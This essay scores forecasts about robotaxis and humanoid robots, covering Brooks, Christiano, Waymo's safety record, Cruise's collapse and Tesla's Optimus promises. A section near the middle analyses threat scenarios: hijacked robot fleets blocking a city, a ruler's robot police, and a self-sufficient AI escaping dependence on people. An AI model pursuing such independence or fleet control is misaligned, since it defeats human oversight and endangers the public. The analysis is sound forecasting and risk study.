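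Cars in California made an average of about 1,760 of these stops a day. Bloomberg estimates that the state has more than 2,100 of the cars, so the average car needed this kind of help less than once a day. The figure may leave out advice that cars receive without stopping, so they could be in contact more often than this. Even so, Brooks's "every few miles" looks far too frequent for help that a passenger would notice.

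Brooks has better evidence on how much the cars depend on that help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo had to suspend the service. This suggests that help can be essential even if cars rarely need it, especially when many need it at once.

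Brooks saw a smaller example outside his house. A Waymo repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck while the driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out beyond the truck. Brooks walked at the car three times to make it back off. Eventually it turned around and left, and he inferred that a remote worker had told it to.

Both cases still fit SAE's definition of Level 4, because the remote staff only advised the cars. Brooks can use a stricter definition, and he says that in 2018 he meant cars that were "really driverless". But his written prediction doesn't mention remote help, and he raised the objection only after the appearance of services that would otherwise have proved him wrong.

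Brooks has also relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction, where he now accepts services in which a remote person can intervene and excludes only those with a safety driver. This makes the prediction easier to falsify, so he wasn't protecting himself. But if a Waymo with remote help counts as a driverless taxi for that prediction, it should also count in a single city, and he then can't defend the 2032 date by pointing to remote help.

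The defence about stopping places is stronger, because it rests on the words he wrote. His forecast required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and he explained in 2018 that he meant what Uber and ordinary taxis could already do. Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. A scorer could take "arbitrary" literally and treat the prediction as still correct, or decide that a short walk does not matter and mark it wrong by about seven years. The second reading seems fairer, because few people in 2018 would have guessed that the forecast depended on the last hundred metres, and Uber passengers sometimes have to walk too.

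### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets, and lost them. When the date came, he thought Phoenix was the only city that might clearly have qualified. San Francisco was arguable because Waymo and its rival Cruise still had waiting lists there.

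In April 2016 he had given ten cities a 60 percent chance. He lowered this to 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017 and to less than 50 percent by 2018. In 2023 he thought that 30 to 40 percent would have been right given the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60 percent.

A forecast with a probability needs a score that takes the probability into account. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

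score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Christiano's forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36, while 35 percent would have scored about 0.12 and 10 percent would have scored 0.01. But a single event can't show whether 10 percent was a good forecast or a lucky one. His dozen bets don't solve this problem, because nearly all of them were on the same question, so he was bound to win or lose most of them together.

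Later events give his view some support. According to FutureSearch, Waymo was in 11 cities by April 2026, so it reached ten less than three years after his deadline. That is late, but it suggests that ten cities by 2023 had been a realistic possibility. Christiano also noted that the pandemic had set ride-hailing back.

Christiano's experience is also a useful correction to Brooks's chart. Executives were promising driverless cars within a few years, but the people Christiano consulted in technology and universities mostly thought a 50 percent chance of driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high. Three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Asking engineers in private would have produced a better forecast than reading press releases.

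When Christiano lost his bets in July 2023, he made a second forecast. He guessed that in about two and a half years, around the start of 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. In April 2026 Waymo served 11 cities, and all but Orlando were among the 50 largest. If a city counts only once anyone can use the service, the tenth probably came closer to October, since San Antonio was one of the ten. His date was three to nine months too early, which is very good for a forecast of this kind. The question was easier than the one he had bet on in 2016, though, because by 2023 Waymo was already driving the public around Phoenix.

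## Finding the causes of delay and which of them carry over

Robotaxis arrived years later than most companies had promised, then spread quickly. A forecaster who knows only that they were late can do little more than add some years to every new promise about robots. A better forecast requires knowing what caused the delay, because some of the obstacles would slow any machine but others would not slow a weapon.

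### Rare events and the last 1 percent

A car can handle the great majority of miles by keeping to its lane, stopping at red lights and giving way to pedestrians. The rest involve a huge number of situations that are each rare, such as a worker waving traffic through a red light or a child running out from behind a parked car.

In a debate with Cotra on self-sufficient AI, Lee recalled that ten years earlier Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of cases correctly. Observers thought they could extrapolate from there to 99.99 percent, but how long that would take turned out to be very hard to predict.

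Suppose a car meets one tricky situation per mile. If it handles 99 percent of them correctly, it makes a mistake every 100 miles, and at 99.99 percent it makes one every 10,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles, so even the better car would be unacceptable if more than about one in 26 of its mistakes injured someone. Each tenfold improvement takes more work than the last because engineers fix the common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer, so a car has to drive about ten times as far to meet each one, and they have less in common, so each repair fixes fewer of them.

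Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that one of the most important lessons of his lost bets was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic benchmarks. One of his readers added that solving what everybody regards as the main obstacle tends to expose many smaller ones.

A chatbot's developer can often reduce errors by using a larger network, but a car has to carry the computer that runs its network and power it from its battery. Another reader roughly estimated that a Tesla's chip used less than 1 percent of the battery's energy over ten hours of driving. By the same estimate, a computer ten times as large would cut the car's range by about 6 percent and add a lot to its price, and another tenfold increase would cripple the car. Humanoids and small drones have much smaller batteries, so this limit is probably tighter for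 them, whatever their purpose.

### Proving that a car is safe

A company with a safe car still has to show that it is safe, which takes an enormous amount of driving because deaths are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving is needed in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND.

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The chance of a death in any one mile, F, was therefore 0.0000000109. The chance of driving a mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. A car no safer than a human driver could get through n miles without a death by luck, and Rⁿ is the probability of that luck. To have confidence C that luck is not the explanation, the car has to drive far enough that

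1 − Rⁿ = C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 percent confidence, n is about 275 million miles. As a quick check, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and when the average is three, the chance of having none is about 5 percent. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent would take longer, because the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. That means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and similar ones rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.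 This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, since the formula above doesn't use the bell curve.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars' safety by test-driving before it sold rides. Waymo has since gathered the miles by selling rides, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They now drive about 6 million miles a week, a pace that would cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and 8.8 billion miles in 28 years.

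Those miles included at least one death. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* mentions a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, who died after running into the back of a Waymo and then being hit by another car. A former Waymo adviser wrote that the company was apparently not at fault. But RAND's method counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the distance required from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The rate of 1.09 also covers every kind of American road, so it is only a rough standard for a city taxi. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

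Injuries are common enough to measure, and here Waymo's results are very strong.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58. Its advantage was greatest in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo against 169 for human drivers. Even a careful self-driving car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* lists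 many serious crashes in which somebody else hit the Waymo.

Waymo chose the method, though it has published it in peer-reviewed journals and releases the data. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones. The figures exclude freeways and don't cover driving in snow. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published an independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer that caused an injury. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

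*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) had taken the opposite view in January. The IIHS study largely settles the question for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets. Zipper is still right that we don't know about deaths, or about the other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

### When every car needs help at once

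The power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in December 2025 began with a fire at a substation. The power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of the junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

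The cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock to the scale of the power cut. The company also admitted that a spike in requests had created a backlog, and that the slow replies had added to the congestion.

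A small remote staff can look after a large fleet as long as the cars get stuck at different times. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's Californian cars stopped for remote help about 1,760 times on an average day. The fleet was smaller during the earlier power cut, but if only a quarter of its 7,000 crossings at dark signals led to a request, the staff would have received about that many requests within a few hours.

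The backlog then got worse, because each car waiting for an answer blocked the cars behind it, many of which were also Waymos. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam can mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car in isolation. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

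Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. Brooks compared the confirmation check to a debugging feature engineers had left in the product, and thought Waymo was solving the problem by removing it. He worried more about the next big earthquake, which might bring down the mobile network while remote and roadside workers were looking after themselves. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, but they would be busy too. The update also helps only when traffic lights fail. On 4 July 2026, according to Brooks, Waymo's cars caused jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco as crowds arrived for the fireworks.

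### How Cruise lost its permission to operate

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In mid-2023, one of Christiano's readers listed seven cities where Cruise was already operating or had just announced a service. Late that year, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then trapped her underneath and dragged her. According to Futurism, the company imploded after this accident. General Motors suspended the service within months and closed it for good in December 2024.

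The accident was the kind of rare event that is hard to prepare for, but Cruise's conduct also mattered. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, including this accident. A taxi company can operate only where officials and the public tolerate it, and a low crash rate over millions of miles gives it little protection if regulators stop believing what it tells them.

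Waymo has survived accidents so far. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 6 miles per hour. Lee (2026), in *The feds are probing Waymo's behavior around school children*, reported that the child had minor injuries and that federal officials were investigating. Waymo published its own account, which said the child had suddenly come out from behind a tall SUV. It kept operating, and more than doubled its number of cities by October. The injuries were much milder than in Cruise's case, so we can't tell from the comparison how much Waymo's openness helped. Waymo can still lose permission quickly, as it did in November when California banned its cars from freeways.

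Some of the public's resistance does not require officials to act. By 2023 protesters in San Francisco had found that they could disable a driverless car with a traffic cone.

### Work that the driver used to do

Removing the driver saves a wage, but a taxi driver also shuts the doors, wipes the seats, refuels the car and talks to police officers at road closures. Waymo has to pay other people to do these jobs. Brooks counts three groups who deal with cars on the road: customer agents, remote staff who give the cars commands, and gig workers who go out to fix small problems. There are also tow-truck drivers and depot workers. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. Empty trips add to the cost, since nearly half of Waymo's miles in California earn nothing.

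Pavement delivery robots are a simpler example of the same problem. About six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee visited a university where the company Starship was using them to deliver lunch. The robots, which were boxes on wheels that moved at four miles per hour, worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but he suspected some mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin margins. Brooks's account of delivery robots in general supports him on labour, because each delivery involves at least a worker to load the food, a customer to take it out and a remote operator in case of trouble.

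Starship's deliveries grew steadily but not explosively. Figures that Christiano's readers collected show about 1.5 million deliveries in the 16 months to October 2021 and about 2 million in the next 18 months. If thin margins kept growth from being faster, even a machine that needs no further breakthrough can take many years to spread.

### Early promises and slow deployment

The incentive to announce early dates differs from the other causes because it makes forecasts wrong without slowing development. An early date attracts investors, customers and engineers, and by the time it passes the company has already spent the money. Brooks's 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* accuses promoters of using such promises to manipulate capital markets. Investors don't have to believe the promises to put money in. As Christiano noted, even a modest chance of success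 could have justified the high valuations of self-driving companies. A high valuation is therefore poor evidence that investors expect the product on time.

Brooks argues that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research.** A new idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
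- **Hype.** An idea can go from obscurity to the sides of buses in under a year.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
- **Reshaping the economy.** This takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use, as with electricity in homes or container shipping.

Self-driving cars are one of Brooks's examples. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. The idea began to look practical to most people only in 2007, after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless cars. Brooks first rode in Google's car in 2012, and he still considers Waymo's fleet tiny.

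The distinction is useful, but the numbers depend heavily on the starting date. Robotaxis took more than 30 years to reach paying passengers if we count from the 1987 talk, and six years to reach about 4,500 cars if we count from Waymo's public opening in Phoenix in 2020. The starting date for humanoids is also ambiguous, since Brooks was building them at MIT in 1992. A forecaster who treats them as a new idea will get a much later date than one who thinks the research is nearly done. The 50-year figure is also the wrong one for most of the dangers, because a robot force could hold a capital city long before robots had reshaped the economy.

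Brooks's own scorecard contains two cases of faster deployment. In one, SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. At that growth rate, going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million would take about 21 years.

The other is the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany developed in the early 1940s. Germany first used it in September 1944, after more than a thousand test launches, and fired 3,172 at targets in five countries over the remaining eight months of the war. Brooks cites it as a record for rockets, but it is also the best case here of a wartime weapon avoiding the usual delays. Germany still needed engines, fuel and launch crews, but it didn't have to prove the V-2 safe, license it or sell it at a profit. But a missile only has to work once, so the V-2 is a better precedent for explosive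 drones than for robots that have to patrol a city every day.

### Which delays would hold back a dangerous use

A driverless taxi service needs permission, a profit and near-perfect safety. Someone who wants to use robots to do harm may need none of these, but still needs enough working robots, electricity to run them and a way to repair them. The table rates how much each cause would directly hold back five uses of robots, based on judgement rather than measurement. It omits early promises because they distort forecasts but don't hold back the machines themselves.

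| Cause of delay | Paid service | Army at war | Attacker with a hijacked fleet | Ruler's robot police | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Strong |
| Proof of safety | Strong | Little | None | Little | None |
| Need for remote staff | Strong | Some | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Permits and public anger | Strong | Little | None | Some, before the takeover | Little |
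| Unit costs | Strong | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Hardware, power, repair and numbers | Strong | Strong | Little at first, then strong | Strong | Strong |

An army can tolerate some failures because it can send another machine, whereas a taxi company can't make up for a crash with later safe trips. If a drone reaches its target only half the time, four drones sent separately have a 94 percent chance that at least one gets through. But an army can't ignore errors, since a machine that sometimes fires on its own side is worse than none. Budgets, safety tests and lawyers also slow an army in peacetime, so an estimate based on peacetime progress could give a date that is much too late if a war breaks out.

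An attacker who hijacks a commercial fleet avoids nearly all of these delays, because the owner has already obtained the permits, paid for the cars and put them on the road. The power cut suggests that such an attacker might not have to make the cars hit anyone, because stationary cars were enough to block junctions across a city and could also delay ambulances. But hijackers can only take over robots that exist, so whatever slows down Waymo or a humanoid maker also limits the largest possible attack. This indirect protection shrinks as the companies deploy more robots.

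Remote staff are a more serious obstacle for a ruler than they look, because if his robot police stop and wait for human instructions whenever something unusual happens, he still depends on people who can refuse. Opponents would also try to create such situations. The traffic cone worked because the car's designers had not prepared it for one, and a crowd facing robots would have good reason to look for something similar. Unlike a taxi company, though, a ruler might accept robots that respond to confusion with violence.

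Self-sufficient AI would face the hardest version of the problem, because it would have no remote staff or repair crews. Its machines would have to cope with every rare failure in mines, power stations and chip factories. It would not need anyone's permission once it was independent, but until then it would probably depend on robots that companies had built and deployed under the usual constraints.

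### Is driving an unusually demanding job?

Christiano thought that many people put too much weight on the single example of self-driving cars when they concluded that the need for reliability would delay AI everywhere. Even for people, driving is known as a job that depends on vigilance. Most minutes are easy, and what matters most is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Most jobs aren't like that. A software engineer can write tests, think again and correct an error before it harms anyone, whereas a driver has to make a long series of snap decisions without being able to check them.

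He also rejected the idea that driving is easy and that AI should therefore have mastered it long before office work. Driving may only seem easy because people evolved to perceive the world and react quickly. The experience with cars lowered his expectations for AI, but only modestly. In 2023 he still gave about a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would.

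His comparison was with work at a computer, however, and robots lack some of its advantages. A robot can refold a shirt, but it can't undo dropping a pan of hot oil or falling on a toddler, and it has to get it right every time it helps an old man out of bed. The need for reliability will probably delay home robots about as much as it delayed self-driving cars. Factories are easier because the owner can fence off the robots, keep the surroundings the same and put a technician nearby, but a robot that stops the production line every hour still costs more than the worker it replaced.

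In his reply, Lee says he expects short battery life, wear and repair costs to hold humanoids back, as well as safety. The pavement robots are good evidence for this, because they spread slowly even though they move at walking pace and need far less split-second judgement than a car. Christiano may be right that driving needs unusual vigilance, but the delays could still carry over to other robots for reasons that have little to do with vigilance.

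Unlike Lee, Cotra thinks humanoids' "brains" are more likely than their bodies to be holding them back, as she believes was the case with cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make the robots already in warehouses and laboratories useful, but if Lee is right, running that software would soon wear out their motors.

Wear matters more as the number of robots grows. Lee granted that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could get by with humanoids that broke down once a week by repairing or replacing them. A thousand such robots would need about 140 repairs a day, which one large workshop might manage. Ten million would need about 1.4 million a day, spread over every place where they worked.

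## Scoring past forecasts for humanoid robots

Makers of humanoid robots have been poor at predicting when their robots will do useful work, but better at predicting when they will build the robots. A forecaster judging a new promise should therefore first check which of the two it is about.

### Humanoids before Optimus

Honda began research on walking robots in 1986 and unveiled ASIMO, a child-sized humanoid, in 2000. ASIMO could climb stairs, and in 2008 it conducted the Detroit Symphony Orchestra. Honda hoped such robots would eventually help people at home, but it built only about 100 ASIMOs and stopped developing the robot in 2018.

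Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks founded in 2008, got much further commercially. By Brooks's account, it delivered thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years without a break, when its owner shut it down in late 2025. Brooks says no one else has deployed humanoids doing real work at that scale. His claim relies on a generous definition of "humanoid", because neither robot had legs and Sawyer had only one arm. Rethink closed in 2018 despite these sales.

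### Tesla's promises for Optimus

Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, with a dancer in a robot costume standing in for the machine. The table compares his main dated promises with what happened.

| When | Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A working prototype | 2022 | One walked on stage in September 2022 | True |
| June 2024 | A thousand or more robots working in Tesla's factories | 2025 | None in significant use | False |
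| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built and doing useful things | End of 2025 | None in significant use | False |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | None; now expected around the end of 2027 | Almost certainly false |
| October 2025 | Version 3 unveiled | February or March 2026 | Postponed to mid-2026 or later | False |
| January 2026 | Production starts at Fremont, California | End of 2026 | Tesla reported the first robots in October | True |
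| January 2026 | Significant production volume | Probably the end of 2026 | Tesla has published no count | Can't be scored |
| April 2026 | Production starts at a second factory, in Texas | Around summer 2027 | Factory under construction | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | | Not yet due |

In January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year, but that the company would probably fall short (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). His own forecast was "several thousand", and he was confident that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. People often misquote this as a promise of 10,000 robots. A fair scorer would judge him on the several thousand, not the 10,000.

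A year later, Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development. It had done some basic tasks, but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", as quoted in Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). The headline slightly overstates what he said, since a basic task could be useful. Musk didn't answer when asked how many robots Tesla had, and Electrek found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds in 2025. The forecast was false on any reasonable reading.

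This miss is worse than most of Musk's misses on cars because he was forecasting only 11 months ahead, about robots that his own company would build and use in its own factories. He needed no regulator's permission and no customers. His robotaxi record suggested that his short-range forecasts deserved more trust than his long-range ones, but this miss shows that a short range may add little reliability when the product doesn't yet work.

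Musk warned investors that the timing was uncertain because Tesla was designing "the train and the tracks and the station" all at once. He also complained that the press reports when he is late but never when he is early, and cited the Shanghai car factory as a project that finished early. He has a point, but the two Optimus promises that came true, showing a prototype and starting a production line, did not require the robot to do anything well.

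On the same call he imagined production growing fivefold every year until Tesla was making 100 million robots annually. Starting from 5,000 a year, that would take a little over six years, but Tesla never produced the first several thousand. Before relying on the growth rate in a humanoid company's plan, forecasters should check whether the company has built the first year's robots.

### The delays to version 3

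Version 3 is the first Optimus that Tesla designed for mass production. In October 2025 the company planned to unveil it in February or March 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In January 2026 Musk said the unveiling would probably be "in a few months", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). On the April call the date was the middle of the year, and Musk later suggested on the same call waiting until nearer the start of production.

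In *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026), Musk said that the robot worked but its appearance needed finishing, and that competitors study Tesla's videos frame by frame and copy what they see. Fear of copying is a believable reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient, because nobody outside Tesla can tell a robot kept secret from one that isn't ready.

Tesla has nevertheless committed a factory to Optimus. In January it announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X to make room for a robot that Fortune (2026) called "still largely experimental". Giving up products that sell is better evidence of a company's intentions than a date on an earnings call, but these two cars were a small part of Tesla's output. In the first quarter of 2026, all of its models other than the Model 3 and Model Y made up only about 3 percent of the vehicles it produced.

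In April, Musk expected production to start in late July or August. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) showed the line still under construction in July, and said the first robots would collect training data and help develop new functions. Tesla announced on 21 October that production had begun, at most about two months later than Musk had expected. Tesla still met the broader target of starting before the end of the year.

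Tesla said these were its first humanoids built to the quality it needs for mass production, but 易 notes that the company gave no output, order or sales figures. Musk expects production to increase slowly. Lambert reports that most of the equipment is in place for a line designed to make about 20,000 robots a week, but that reaching this rate will take at least a year. Musk said Tesla still has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

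### What "at scale" means in late 2027

On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that he gave no number of robots. "At scale" could mean 500 robots a month or 50,000, so anyone scoring the forecast will have to choose a number for him.

Reports also differ on when Optimus will reach homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Musk thought it could happen in roughly a year. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reported that the first customers would use it for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and that homes would follow as production grew. Both could be right if a few households get one early, but they would lead to very different estimates of how many robots will be in homes in 2028.

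A better resolution criterion would be that Tesla has delivered at least 1,000 robots to other companies by 31 December 2027. Requiring half of them to work a full shift without an operator would be better still, because Tesla could easily meet the delivery target with robots that still need operators.

In January 2025, Musk's "very rough guess" for outside deliveries was the second half of 2026, about 20 months away. In October 2026, he expected them around the end of 2027, about 14 months away. Almost 21 months of work had shortened the expected wait by only about six months. An estimate that relies on Musk's current date should allow for at least one more delay of similar size.

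### Capacity, production, sales and work

Announcements about humanoids tend to blur four figures:

- **Design capacity** is the number of robots a factory could make in a year if everything worked as planned.
- **Robots built** are finished machines, including those that the maker keeps for testing or training.
- **Robots sold** have gone to a customer who paid for them, which excludes loans and non-binding orders.
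- **Robots doing paid work without teleoperation** earn money for someone while no distant person controls their movements.

For Optimus, only the planned production capacity is impressive. The Fremont line is designed to make 1 million robots a year. Tesla's long-term goal for its Texas factory is 10 million a year, about as many as all the cars it has ever delivered. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots it has built, opened orders or announced a price, and it reports no revenue from the robot. There is no public evidence of an Optimus doing paid work for anyone outside Tesla.

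In a note in its July report, Tesla warns investors that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. The table above the note gives no capacity for Optimus, and that entry was still blank in October.

Tesla's Cybertruck pickup shows how large the gap between capacity and production can be. Tesla lists capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year, or about 31,000 a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, it made 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. Even if all of these were Cybertrucks, the line ran at about 28 percent of capacity more than two years after the first deliveries. Tesla also still has to find out what Optimus can do, while people already knew how to use a pickup truck.

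Which figure matters depends on the danger. The number of robots built is the upper limit on the size of a hijacked fleet. For robot police or an AI that does without people, the fourth figure matters most, but companies publish it least often.

### Figure, 1X, Agility, AgiBot and Unitree

Tesla is not clearly ahead of its rivals. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by Hyundai, look at least as far along. Several other companies have shipped more robots or put them into paid work. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, including only about 150 each from Tesla, Figure and Agility.

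| Maker | Target or design capacity | Deliveries by the end of 2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure (US) | 12,000 a year at its first plant; 100,000 robots over four years | About 150 in 2025 | Loading metal parts at a BMW factory |
| 1X (US and Norway) | Tests in a few hundred homes in 2025 | Orders open; customer deliveries planned for 2026 | Housework, with teleoperation for unfamiliar jobs |
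| Agility (US) | More than 10,000 a year at its Oregon plant | About 150 in 2025 | Moving plastic crates in warehouses |
| AgiBot (China) | 3,000 to 5,000 robots in 2025 | Built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 | Reception work, factory trials and data collection |
| Unitree (China) | No comparable target | More than 5,500 in 2025 | Research, teaching and entertainment |

AgiBot is the clearest case of a target met. Early in 2025 it planned to build up to 5,000 robots that year, about as many as Musk expected from Tesla. It had built about 1,000 by that January and finished its 5,000th in December, so it made around 4,000 during the year. Some had wheels, some were small, and many were given undemanding work, but AgiBot's target was for the number of robots built.

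Figure and Agility have the better evidence of real work. Figure said its robots ran for about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The single Sawyer robot in Oregon ran about 28 times as long, though its task was much easier because it stood in one place.

Agility's Digit robot began paid work at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024 and had moved more than 100,000 crates there by November 2025. That averages about 200 a day, which one person could probably move in an hour or two. Agility's factory was designed to build more than 10,000 Digits a year, more than 60 times the company's estimated shipments.

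1X took orders for its household robot, Neo, in October 2025 at $20,000 each. It told buyers that, with the owner's permission, an employee could remotely steer the robot through chores it had not learned. We therefore cannot use sales of Neo to count the households that have a robot that works by itself. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every humanoid company's plans for customers' homes involved teleoperation.

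Unitree sells the most affordable humanoids, and most of its early buyers wanted robots to program, study or use in stage shows. Its sales are larger than those of any American maker, but they are weak evidence of whether humanoids can replace workers. All these delivery figures are about a year old. Shipments grew several-fold in 2025, so the current numbers are probably much higher.

AgiBot could plan its production because a company largely controls how many robots it builds, as long as it can get the parts and someone will take the machines. Getting robots to do useful work depends on unsolved research, which nobody can schedule. A company that already makes thousands of robots therefore deserves some trust when it sets a near-term production target, but much less when it gives a date for replacing workers.

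### Brooks's forecast for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He added that walking humanoids would remain too dangerous to be near people unless someone invented new kinds of mechanical systems. His technical reasons concern touch, training data and the energy of a fall. His historical reason is that companies are promising humanoids will spread far faster than any earlier technology did, including mobile phones and the internet.

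One chief executive he cites expected humanoids in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million robots, roughly a thousand times as many as makers shipped worldwide in 2025. Shipments would have to quadruple every year for five years, with most of the robots going to American homes.

Some people in the industry share his doubts. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Both men sell robots and would gain from more excitement, so their caution is better evidence than a rival's optimism. But their comments are a year old, and the software has improved since.

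Falling prices are the most obvious reason to doubt Brooks. Unitree's full-sized H1 cost around $90,000 in 2023, its smaller G1 started at $16,000 in 2024, and its R1 started at $5,900 in 2025. Few technologies become that much cheaper in two years, though some of the drop comes from making smaller robots. The cheapest versions of the G1 and R1 also lack working fingers, so even very large sales of them would not refute his forecast about hands.

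Cheap robots could still undermine the forecast indirectly. A laboratory that could once afford one humanoid can now buy several, break them and try again. Thousands of such laboratories would find solutions faster than a few rich companies. Large fleets would also collect the data on contact with real objects that developers now lack. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the robots having hands that can sense touch and survive the work.

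The results from Physical Intelligence, whose robots do household jobs with simple two-fingered grippers, are a stronger challenge. If the software controlling these robots keeps improving, Brooks could be right about hands, but anyone who took his forecast to mean that robots would not be useful before 2036 would still be badly wrong.

His wording makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. He allows that dexterity "may improve markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic, and he doesn't say how good a robot hand would have to be to count against him. His own test, a package delivery that a nine-year-old could manage, would be a much better criterion. If a robot on general sale can pass it nine times out of ten before 2036, most people would reasonably say he had been too pessimistic.

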